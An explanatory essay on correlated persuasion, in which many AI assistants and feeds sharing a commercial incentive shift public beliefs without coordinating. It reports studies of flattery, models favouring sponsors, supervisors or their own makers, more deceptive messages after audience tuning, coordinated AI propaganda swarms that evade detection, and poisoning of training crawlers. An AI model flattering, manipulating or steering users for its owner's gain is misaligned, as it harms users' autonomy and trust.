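# Correlated persuasion when many AI systems share an incentive to shift beliefs

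## What correlated persuasion is

Correlated persuasion occurs when many separate systems push people's beliefs in the same direction without having agreed to do so. Suppose that ten rival companies each run an AI assistant and earn a commission on sales that begin in it. People ask the assistants ordinary questions, such as whether a five-year-old phone will last another winter or whether a sore back calls for a new mattress. Each assistant has ended up recommending a purchase in 52 or 54 cases out of 100, while an adviser with no stake would do so in 50. The companies' engineers have never met, and the assistants exchange no messages. Hardly any user could notice so small a bias in a single conversation, and a user who tries a second assistant will meet much the same bias there. Across a whole country, though, people may become slightly more likely to think they need to buy something to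 solve a problem.

Like chatbots, recommendation feeds and advertising systems can behave this way. A recommendation feed writes nothing but chooses which posts, videos or products people see, and an advertising system chooses which paid messages they see. All of these systems reach very large numbers of people, and their owners usually tune them to a commercial measure.

Correlated persuasion requires many AI systems to push beliefs in the same direction, so that the average belief moves. Ten assistants could share a chatty tone, favourite words and even factual errors without moving public opinion in any particular direction. The forum essay *Will AI make everything more correlated* raises the wider worry about AI increasing correlations across many domains at once. According to another forum essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems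 that tell people what they want to hear. If all ten assistants did this, keen shoppers would grow keener and thrifty users thriftier, so the average belief about buying might not move at all, even though the assistants behaved almost identically. A gain shared by several owners can lead their systems to move the average, but a coordinated campaign or a common underlying model can produce a pattern that looks the same from outside.

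### Persuasion and manipulation

Economists tend to define persuasion by the sender's interest. In *Persuasion*, a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define a persuasive message as one from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition covers both informative and uninformative messages but excludes payment and coercion. It fits advertising well but recommendation feeds less well, because a feed sends no message of its own and perhaps nobody wanted the change in behaviour that followed.

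*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, whether or not the systems intend to. Leaving out intent is practical because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, many definitions in this area rely on belief and intention, and researchers dispute whether language models have either. On one widely accepted account, for example, a liar must disbelieve a statement and intend someone else to believe it. Correlated persuasion requires the broad definition, although that definition also covers much that is harmless or useful, such as an assistant correcting a user's mistake about battery life.

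Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which they define as influence that deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, in their terms, offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. By contrast, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose covertness as one dividing line, meaning the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them.

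Philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which explain manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each account fits at least one ordinary case poorly. Nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive, yet many people would call it manipulative.

Correlated persuasion need not involve manipulation in any of these senses. An assistant might give three true reasons to replace the phone and leave out the one good reason to keep it. Whether that selection amounts to manipulation is debatable, and on a small scale few people would object. The February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* place transparent persuasion that respects a person's autonomy outside the European Union's ban on manipulative AI,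 and state that advertising is not inherently manipulative. All ten assistants could stay within those limits in every conversation. A user may also know that her own assistant earns a commission but not that the other nine lean the same way. A definition built around one influencer and one target is likely to miss this form of covertness.

### Optimisers and incentives

An optimiser is a system, or a company running one, that keeps adjusting its output to raise a measured quantity such as sales or time spent. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft. Its developers explicitly optimised its design for the number of conversational turns in a session. A company can be an optimiser even when its model never changes, for example if it tries two versions of an assistant's instructions every week and keeps whichever sells more.

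This usage does not depend on a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the goal that a system's behaviour appears to optimise from any goal that the system uses in its internal search. Only the behaviour matters for the ten assistants, because an assistant that reliably tilts its advice towards purchases has the same effect on its users whether or not it internally represents a purchase as a goal.

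The word "incentive" applies to both the owner and the system. An owner has an incentive to bring about a belief if the owner gains when people hold it, and several independent owners share an incentive if each would gain from the same belief. For the system, Carroll and colleagues informally define an incentive for a behaviour as existing if that behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. They also describe a more exact version that uses a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows running from the system's action, through whatever the action affects, to the score that training raises. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path from action to score runs through it.

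In the shopping case, the path runs from the recommendation to the user's belief that a new phone is worth the money, then to the purchase, and then to the commission. The score counts only commissions, but because the belief lies on the path, changing it is one way to raise the score. The system may never learn to do this. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons an incentive can go unused, so a shared incentive does not by itself establish that any persuasion takes place.

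### The push and how to read its size

A system's push is the average change in a belief caused by using that system instead of a neutral one. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so if half the users move up ten points and the other half move down ten, the push is zero even though every user's belief has changed.

Suppose that people rate their agreement with the statement "an old phone is usually worth replacing" on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the pushes of the ten assistants range from −1 to +5 points with an average of +2. One can then write the push of each assistant as

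*p = c + d*

where *c* is the common component, here +2, and *d* is whatever is peculiar to that assistant, here anything from −3 to +3. If the assistants have equal numbers of users, the peculiarities cancel when one averages over them. The common component does not cancel, and adding another ninety assistants with the same lean would not reduce it.

The aggregate effect is the change in the whole population's beliefs that all the systems cause. In the simplest case, where each user has one assistant and people don't discuss phones with each other, it equals the average push multiplied by the share of the population that uses an assistant. If 60 per cent of people use one, a common component of 2 points gives an aggregate effect of 1.2 points. In practice, people use several systems and tell each other what they have heard, so the true figure could be larger or smaller.

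Researchers estimate effects of this kind by assigning people at random to use an AI system or not, so that the two groups don't differ systematically from the start. Without random assignment, a study of a shopping assistant would probably compare people who like shopping with people who like it less. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals, then gave each of them a three-in-four chance of discussing the topic with one of six AI models. The rest had a short conversation with a model about travel. Everybody then gave their views again. The travel group was needed because about half of the topics concerned chatbots, and talking to a chatbot about anything might change what a person thinks of them. Subtracting the change in the travel group from the change in the discussion group gives the effect of discussing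 the topic.

Measured persuasion depends on the comparison group and on the instructions given to the models, and studies differ in both. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one option, which is a harder test for the AI because the cards may persuade too. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, so their results show what a model can do on request. Hewitt and colleagues presented their models as discussion partners, which comes closer to measuring how much an ordinary product persuades when nobody has told it to.

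Results are often given in percentage points, a term with two uses that are easy to confuse. One use is to describe a share of people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a 1998 experiment in New Haven in which door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 2.4 percentage points, from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent. The canvassers reached only 27 per cent of the households assigned to them, so if the visits had no effect on the other households, turnout rose by about nine points among those they reached.

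DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjust for this with a "persuasion rate", which divides the change in behaviour by the share of people who received the message and by the share not already persuaded. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but only 10 per cent of the targeted voters received it and 80 per cent would have voted anyway. The rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. A small overall change can therefore come from a strong message that reached few people or from a weak one that reached almost everyone, as with the ten assistants.

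Percentage points can also mean points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, as in the work of Hackenburg and colleagues. An average shift of ten such points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Simon compares such a shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Suppose answers to the phone question average 50, with an SD of 25 points, so that a push of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If the answers follow the usual bell curve, that push moves a person from the middle of the population to above about 58 per cent of it. On a question where people agree more closely, with an SD of 10, the same 5 points are 0.5 SD and move that person above about 69 per cent. Researchers can use SDs to compare studies that used different scales,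 but the size of a change in SDs does not show whether the belief matters or how long the change lasts.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for taking correlated persuasion seriously has five steps, and each could turn out to be false.

1. Many owners gain from the same shift in belief. The ten companies fight over who earns the commission, but all ten earn more if people think that phones wear out sooner. A widespread appetite for persuasive technology is not enough. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes converging incentives to develop it, in entertainment, advertising and propaganda, yet two political parties could buy the same tools and pull voters in opposite directions. The premise fails if owners' gains depend only on who wins the customer, or if gains from different beliefs largely offset one another.

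2. Optimisation turns that gain into output, even if nobody intends it. An engineer who keeps the version of an assistant that earns more commission need never ask why it earns more. If systems tuned for sales or time spent gave the same advice as otherwise identical systems without the tuning, this step would be wrong.

3. Competition does not remove the part of the push that is shared. Users can leave an assistant that leans further than its rivals, but they gain little by leaving when every rival leans about as far. An honest newcomer might win them over, provided they can recognise honesty when they meet it. Evidence that users do recognise it, and that the common component shrinks as they switch, would refute the premise.

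4. Small pushes amount to a real shift in the population. Akbulut and colleagues allow for something similar when they note that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. But effects can fade within days, users can learn to discount what an assistant tells them, and other influences can pull the opposite way. The premise would fall if, after long and heavy use of such systems, people's beliefs stood where they would have stood without them.

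5. Oversight of one system at a time does not see it. An auditor who tests a single assistant finds a few extra purchase recommendations in every hundred, decides that this is within tolerance and has no reason to look at the other nine. To refute this, one would have to show that audits of single systems routinely detect and correct pushes as small as the common component.

If all five premises hold, systems that nobody coordinates, and that each look acceptable when examined alone, can shift a population's beliefs by an amount that matters. The argument needs every premise, so someone who gave each an independent 80 per cent chance of being true would put the whole at about 33 per cent. The premises are not independent, though, because users who readily spot a biased assistant are probably also less persuaded by its advice. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If the systems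 share no gain, there is no reason to expect a common push from this source. If existing audits do catch the push, beliefs still shift, but regulators already have the means to correct it.

The five premises don't require the belief to be false. Ten health assistants whose owners all profit when people stop smoking would also satisfy the first four.

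## Ways many systems come to push in one direction

Several causes could explain why all ten shopping assistants lean towards a purchase. Their owners may have agreed on it, or one company may secretly run all ten. Nine companies may have copied the tenth. The assistants may share training data or an underlying model, or they may read the same web pages before they answer. Or each owner may earn more when its users buy. Several of these causes can operate at once, and the remedies differ. Prosecutors can break up a cartel, but there is no agreement to prosecute if each company independently tuned its product to raise its own sales.

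| Cause of the common direction | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Messages or contracts between owners, or restraint that would cost an owner money unless its rivals held back too |
| One hidden operator | Common payments, servers or account records behind systems that appear unrelated |
| Imitation | One system that moves first, and others that change only after their owners can see what it did |
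| Shared components | A lean that disappears when an owner replaces the base model or training data but keeps the same source of income |
| Shared inputs | A lean that disappears when a system answers without the web pages that the others read |
| Shared incentive | A lean that changes when one owner's incentive reverses while its data and base model stay the same |

### Agreement, hidden operators and imitation

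The owners of several algorithms can explicitly agree to make them act together, as happened in a clear case involving prices rather than beliefs. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on common prices and written code to make their pricing software follow them. The programs visibly moved together, but the crime was the sellers' agreement to fix prices.

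A hidden operator who controls many systems can make them all push in one direction without any agreement. The Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation, ran Twitter accounts under false identities around the 2016 US election. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They warn that AI could remove some of the limits on such human-run campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight, and that can work across several platforms. Investigators usually find networks of false accounts by looking for accounts that behave too similarly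 to be independent. Agents that write in different styles and post at different hours can defeat that method, so records of who pays for the accounts probably matter more.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Southern California simulation that tested how much planning such agents need. Ten AI operators were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag among 40 simulated ordinary users. In one condition the operators knew only this goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted joint tactics. Knowing their teammates raised the density of links among the operators from 0.74 to 0.89, where 1 means that every possible link exists, and joint planning left it at 0.89. Planning did help spread the hashtag, which appeared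 in 42 per cent of original posts with the goal alone, 47 per cent with known teammates and 54 per cent with planning. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents.

The operators that knew only their goal most closely resemble the ten assistants. Their posts scored 0.89 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users and 0.90 and 0.91 for operators in the other two conditions. Most of the similarity therefore didn't depend on operators knowing their teammates. But it shouldn't be attributed to a shared incentive, because one research team gave all ten operators the same mission, much as a hidden operator would, whereas rival companies each write their own instructions.

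Orlando and colleagues also saw agents repeat messages that had already done well for their teammates. Companies copy each other's successes in the same way. In 2016 Instagram introduced Stories, posts that vanish after a day, nearly three years after Snapchat launched a feature of the same name, and Instagram's chief executive openly credited Snapchat. When one company copies another, the copy appears after the original. If all ten assistants had begun to push in the same direction in the same month, before their makers could study one another's products, copying would be a poor explanation.

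### Shared components

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models with shared parts. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed how competing firms can adopt the same algorithm without any agreement and end up worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, without the benefit of an independent opinion about who is best. Under two fairly natural conditions on the candidates and on the errors in rankings, there are algorithms that each firm is better off adopting whatever the other does, but that lead the two firms to hire weaker candidates on average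 than if both had kept their human evaluators.

Real systems more often share parts than whole algorithms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing parts is enough to make systems fail the same people. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same person about once in 1,000 cases. If this happens five times in 1,000, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 5. In the paper's experiments, models trained on identical data generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although their individual error rates were nearly the same.

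Sharing a base model gave mixed results. In the image tests, models built from scratch failed more uniformly than models built on a common base, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suspect the models built from scratch all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, while the base model was trained on far more data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of existing language models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. The average was 60 per cent across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where random picking would give 33 per cent. It was 42 per cent across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random picking would give about 13 per cent. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more,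 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Two Meta models, one of them built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 per cent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such close agreement is a good reason to look for a shared component, but only the makers' records, or a version of the model with the suspected component replaced, could confirm that there is one.

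These figures depend on how much agreement is expected by chance. Two students who both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will often agree without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly lower than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation nearly vanished, because a question that all of those models got wrong was treated as hard. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. A low figure can therefore mean either that the models are independent or that they are so alike that the method mistakes their shared errors for difficult questions.

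An auditor measuring a push can make the same mistake. If the auditor treats the average of the ten assistants as neutral, they will subtract the 2 points that all ten share and find no shared lean.

Different models can also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as for a motto or a product description. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity. The average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the pair. They suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes but leave the question open.

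Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to the same request will look similar on this measure. Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent passed the 0.8 mark that the earlier study had used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80 per cent of the replies mentioned a river, but this similarity serves no owner's interest.

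Retraining can help locate a shared fault. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates failures caused by the training sample from failures caused by random choices during training. If the sample includes no borrowers of a certain kind, every model trained on it may reject such borrowers, and retraining on the same sample will not help much. A fresh run can remove a fault that comes from the random choices.

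### Shared inputs

AI systems that share no components can still come to push the same views if they draw on the same text. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They infer that the network mainly targets the automated crawlers that collect text for language models. A single operator can thus influence many companies' chatbots without controlling any of them. An investigator could test for this influence by asking a chatbot the same questions with those sites available and with them blocked. The test works only if the chatbot looks up the pages as it answers. Once companies have trained their models on the pages, the influence is part of the models themselves, and blocking the sites doesn't remove it.

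Users can also create shared inputs by accident. In *The Invisible Handshake* (United Nations University, May 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala describes people who paste one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. The second chatbot tends to build on the framing it receives, so its agreement only looks like independent confirmation. Marwala offers no measurements, but users can easily check the claim by asking the second chatbot the original question in a new conversation.

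### Reversing one owner's incentive

Suppose one of the ten companies signs a contract with a repair firm and now earns money whenever a user keeps an old phone. It keeps the same data and base model, and its engineers still adjust the assistant's instructions to raise income. If the assistant's push falls from +2 points to −2, the incentive was causing the original push. If the push stays at +2, the cause is something else.

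An intermediate result means that both the incentive and other causes contribute to the push. The original push is *b + i*, where *i* is the part due to the incentive and *b* is everything else. If the new incentive is as strong as the old one, the push after the reversal is *b − i*, so *b* is half the sum of the two measurements and *i* is half the difference. A fall from +2 to +1 would mean that the incentive contributed 0.5 points and other causes 1.5. An investigator would then have to repeat the test at other companies, because one reversal measures *i* for only one company, and the incentive is a shared cause only if *i* has the same sign for most of them.

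In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) ran small versions of this test by asking models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. In some trials the cut would raise the year's income enough to trigger an executive's bonus, and in others the bonus was already safe. A follow-up with four models kept the evidence and the reporting line fixed and changed only who would receive the bonus. When the bonus depended on the cut, the models recommended cutting an extra 12.2 per cent of the budget, compared with when it was safe, if the bonus went to their own supervisor, but only an extra 4.2 per cent if it went to another executive. The size of this 8-point gap is uncertain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 13.4 points. In the main experiment, three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to favour the supervisor.

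In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights for a booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so a preference for sponsored flights could not come from anything the models had learned about a particular airline. They also instructed the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models recommended the sponsored flight least when told to serve only the customer and most when told to serve only the company. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when told to serve only the customer, while Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning moved away from it under every instruction. In both studies, the incentive appeared only in the prompt. A company that tunes a system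 for months to raise revenue might get a larger effect, or one that changing the instructions would not undo.

Telling a model that it is a different model can reverse which of the two it favours. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had GPT-4o match the names of rival models with pleasant and unpleasant words. It favoured GPT over Gemini in 94 per cent of the pairings when told that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2 per cent when told that it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference did not fully reverse, as it showed no clear preference between the two when told that it was ChatGPT.

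Models' loyalty to their own makers would mostly cancel out across companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 unflattering news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies', while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such tendency. This loyalty belongs to *d*, the part of the push specific to each system. If all seven companies' models were too gentle on the AI industry as a whole, that bias would belong to the common component. The study could not detect it, because it compares each model's treatment of its maker with its treatment of the other companies.

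Models do not reliably favour their owners' interests either. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured whether models that write code favour their own maker's services. In its direct tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned 18.8 percentage points towards Google, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned 4.5 points away. *Value Leakage* (2026) varied the company named in a post and found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

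Chatbot advertising is the obvious example of a shared incentive outside the laboratory. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The two rivals now both stand to gain when people who came with a question end up shopping, whether or not their chatbots' answers have changed.

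### Tacit price collusion

Economists know a similar pattern from pricing. Two petrol station owners, for example, could each make a profit at €1.60 a litre but both charge €1.80. Either could cut the price and take the other's customers for a day, but the other would then cut too, and both would earn less for weeks. If both owners expect this, neither cuts, and drivers pay more even though the owners have never spoken.

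Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high even when each is rewarded only for its own profit. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported simulations in which simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then returned to higher prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software but not if only one had.

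Colluding pricing programs closely resemble the ten assistants in some respects, since they exchange no messages, each serves its own owner, and the harm comes from several programs together. But a colluding seller gives up an immediate gain each day that it keeps its price high, and it does so only because it can see its rivals' prices and expects them to retaliate if it cuts its own. An assistant that steers a user towards a purchase earns its commission at once, whatever the other nine do. Collusion should break down if sellers can no longer see their rivals' prices, and adding ninety more sellers would make it much harder to sustain. An assistant's lean should persist even if it cannot observe the other assistants and ninety more are added. Users also cannot see how far an answer leans, whereas buyers can read a price.

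Courts had difficulty telling parallel conduct from conspiracy long before software was involved. In June 1931 the maker of Camel cigarettes raised its list price, and the makers of Lucky Strike and Chesterfield matched it the same day. The US Supreme Court upheld conspiracy convictions against the three companies in 1946 and held that prosecutors did not need to prove a formal agreement.

### The tobacco companies

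In a later, harder case from the same industry, every cigarette company gained if people believed smoking was safe. In the 1950s the companies competed fiercely, running advertisements that promoted filters and claimed lower tar. The shared incentive is enough to explain those advertisements, because each company had reason to run them even if its rivals stopped, and would have had no reason to continue if it had sold its cigarette business.

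The companies also conspired. In December 1953, after reports linking smoking to cancer, the heads of most of the large American firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The following month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and announcing a joint research committee. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. The records test identifies this part of their conduct as conspiracy because the meeting, the statement and the committee all left documents.

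The cigarette companies' restraint in research also suggests that they had an agreement. Competition gave each firm some reason to investigate, because a company that developed a demonstrably safer cigarette could have taken customers from all the others. But an internal Philip Morris memo from 1968 refers to a gentlemen's agreement against biological research in the companies' own laboratories, and to a suspicion that some rivals were breaking it.

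The closest case to a reversed incentive came in 1997, when Liggett, the smallest of the major tobacco companies, settled lawsuits with a group of US states in return for protection from claims that threatened to ruin it. Liggett acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. The settlement had changed its interest in denying this, even though its product and the scientific evidence were the same as before. But Liggett also broke with the other companies in that settlement, so the episode doesn't show whether it stopped denying harm because its incentive changed or because it left the agreement. Both incentive and agreement probably contributed to the companies' public denials, and a court order that ended only the agreement would have left each remaining company with its own reason to keep denying harm.

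## How a shared incentive shapes what AI systems say

AI companies could each gain from at least five beliefs.

| Belief | How an owner gains when users hold it | Evidence that systems encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase is worth making | Commissions and advertising income | Clear in experiments where the instructions favour sponsors; open for ordinary answers |
| The user is right | Better ratings and more return visits | Flattery measured in models from many companies |
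| The conversation should go on | More time spent and fewer cancelled subscriptions | Tactics recorded in companion apps |
| AI is reliable | More use, for more important tasks | A motive, which studies of flattery and advertising do not test |
| Policies that favour AI companies are good | Lighter regulation and public money | A motive, which the same studies do not test |

Of the two beliefs with only a motive behind them, trust in AI is more likely to spread without anyone intending it. People who doubt an assistant's answers probably come back less often, so a company that tunes for return visits could end up with an assistant that sounds more confident than it should. A user's opinion of AI regulation has little effect on clicks or return visits, so an assistant would probably favour lighter regulation only if a company deliberately made it do so. That company would bear the whole risk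 of exposure, while its rivals shared the benefit. An investigator would look for evidence in the assistant's instructions and training data.

### From a measured goal to a push

A company can change beliefs without measuring them. *Tracking Conversations* (Wang and Shafiq, 2026) describes how chatbot providers use analytics, recordings of user sessions and experimentation tools to understand and optimise how people use their products. Of the 20 popular chatbots in the study, 15 passed conversation addresses or identifiers to outside advertising, analytics or social media services.

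Suppose one of the ten shopping companies writes two versions of its assistant's instructions every week. This week, version B tells the assistant to mention that old phones eventually stop receiving security updates. The company shows each version to 100,000 randomly chosen users. Of the users who get version A, 3.0 per cent buy a phone, compared with 3.2 per cent for version B. The gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company keeps version B. Version B has also given its users a slightly lower opinion of old phones, and the company now uses it for everyone.

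Version B could instead have won because its answers were shorter, in which case no change in belief would have come with it. The average weekly increase in the push is roughly

*r × s × m*

where *r* is the correlation between a version's score and its push, *s* is the standard deviation of the push among versions, and *m* is how far the winner typically stands out. If scores follow a bell curve, *m* is 0.56 for the better of two versions and 1.54 for the best of ten. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how selecting for one trait will change another. With a correlation of 0.3 and a spread of 0.5 points, two versions a week add about 0.08 points, which nobody would notice. After 24 weeks the assistant would have a push of 2 points. This assumes that each week's versions vary as much as the last and that the correlation holds, whereas real companies are likely to run out of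 easy gains.

The correlation between a belief and a purchase depends mainly on the users. People who think their phone is failing are more likely to buy a new one, whichever assistant they use. Ten companies that run separate tests should therefore find correlations of the same sign, and their assistants should drift in the same direction. Recommendation feeds can drift in the same way, though the change is in which posts they show rather than in an assistant's instructions.

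Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Small trials suggested that people liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some testers felt its manner was slightly off. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company later said the new signals had weakened the part of training that limited flattery.

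### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment with this kind of selection in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news events. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 people with different biographies, all simulated by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for harmful content.

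The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
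| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Two models from rival companies, trained separately for the same audience, moved in the same direction on four of the five measures. On the fifth, they moved in opposite directions but ended up closer together, which might mean the audience preferred a certain amount of invention. Two models are too few to establish that explanation, but if it is right, tuning for one audience can make systems more alike even when it pushes them in different directions.

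The increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, amounts to about three more disinformation posts in every hundred. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model in 56.3 per cent of contests, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. With text feedback, they won 55.9 per cent, and misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent.

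Selection may not explain all of the increase in misleading claims. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under both methods but won barely more often than before. Training the model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change comes from training itself. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou did not test whether the misleading claims were the reason or whether readers believed them.

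### Flattery and farewells

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can make everyone more confident without changing the average opinion about phones. If each user becomes 3 points more confident of being right, the change in confidence has a common component of 3 points, even though the change in opinion has none.

Flattery is common to models from many companies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. All 102 offered more considerations for a person's initial leaning than against it, and all of them, on average, agreed with and flattered the person. Newer models were no more flattering than older ones. If tuning for approval steadily added flattery, one would expect an upward trend, unless companies were also training against it, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o episode.

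How much a model flatters does not seem to depend on its owner's commercial interest. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found sycophancy in 40 per cent of cases for Mistral's models, 35 per cent for Qwen and 12 per cent for GPT. The rate was 30 per cent for Google's Gemma, which anyone can download, and 11 per cent for Gemini, although Google earns money more directly from Gemini. Among the 12 models with a score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers, those with higher scores flattered less. Pleasing users is therefore not the same as flattering them, perhaps because people also vote for correct answers.

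Owners can reduce flattery quite easily. In the tests for *FIGS* (2026), an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced flattery in all eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But seven of the eight then failed more often by being cold, and about half of these new failures were severe, so a company that fears losing users has a reason to leave the instruction out.

A shared incentive could explain why AI systems all flatter users, since every company gains from satisfied users. The common practice of training models on people's ratings could explain it equally well. To separate the two explanations, one could study a company that earns more when users find out they are wrong, such as a tutoring firm paid by exam results.

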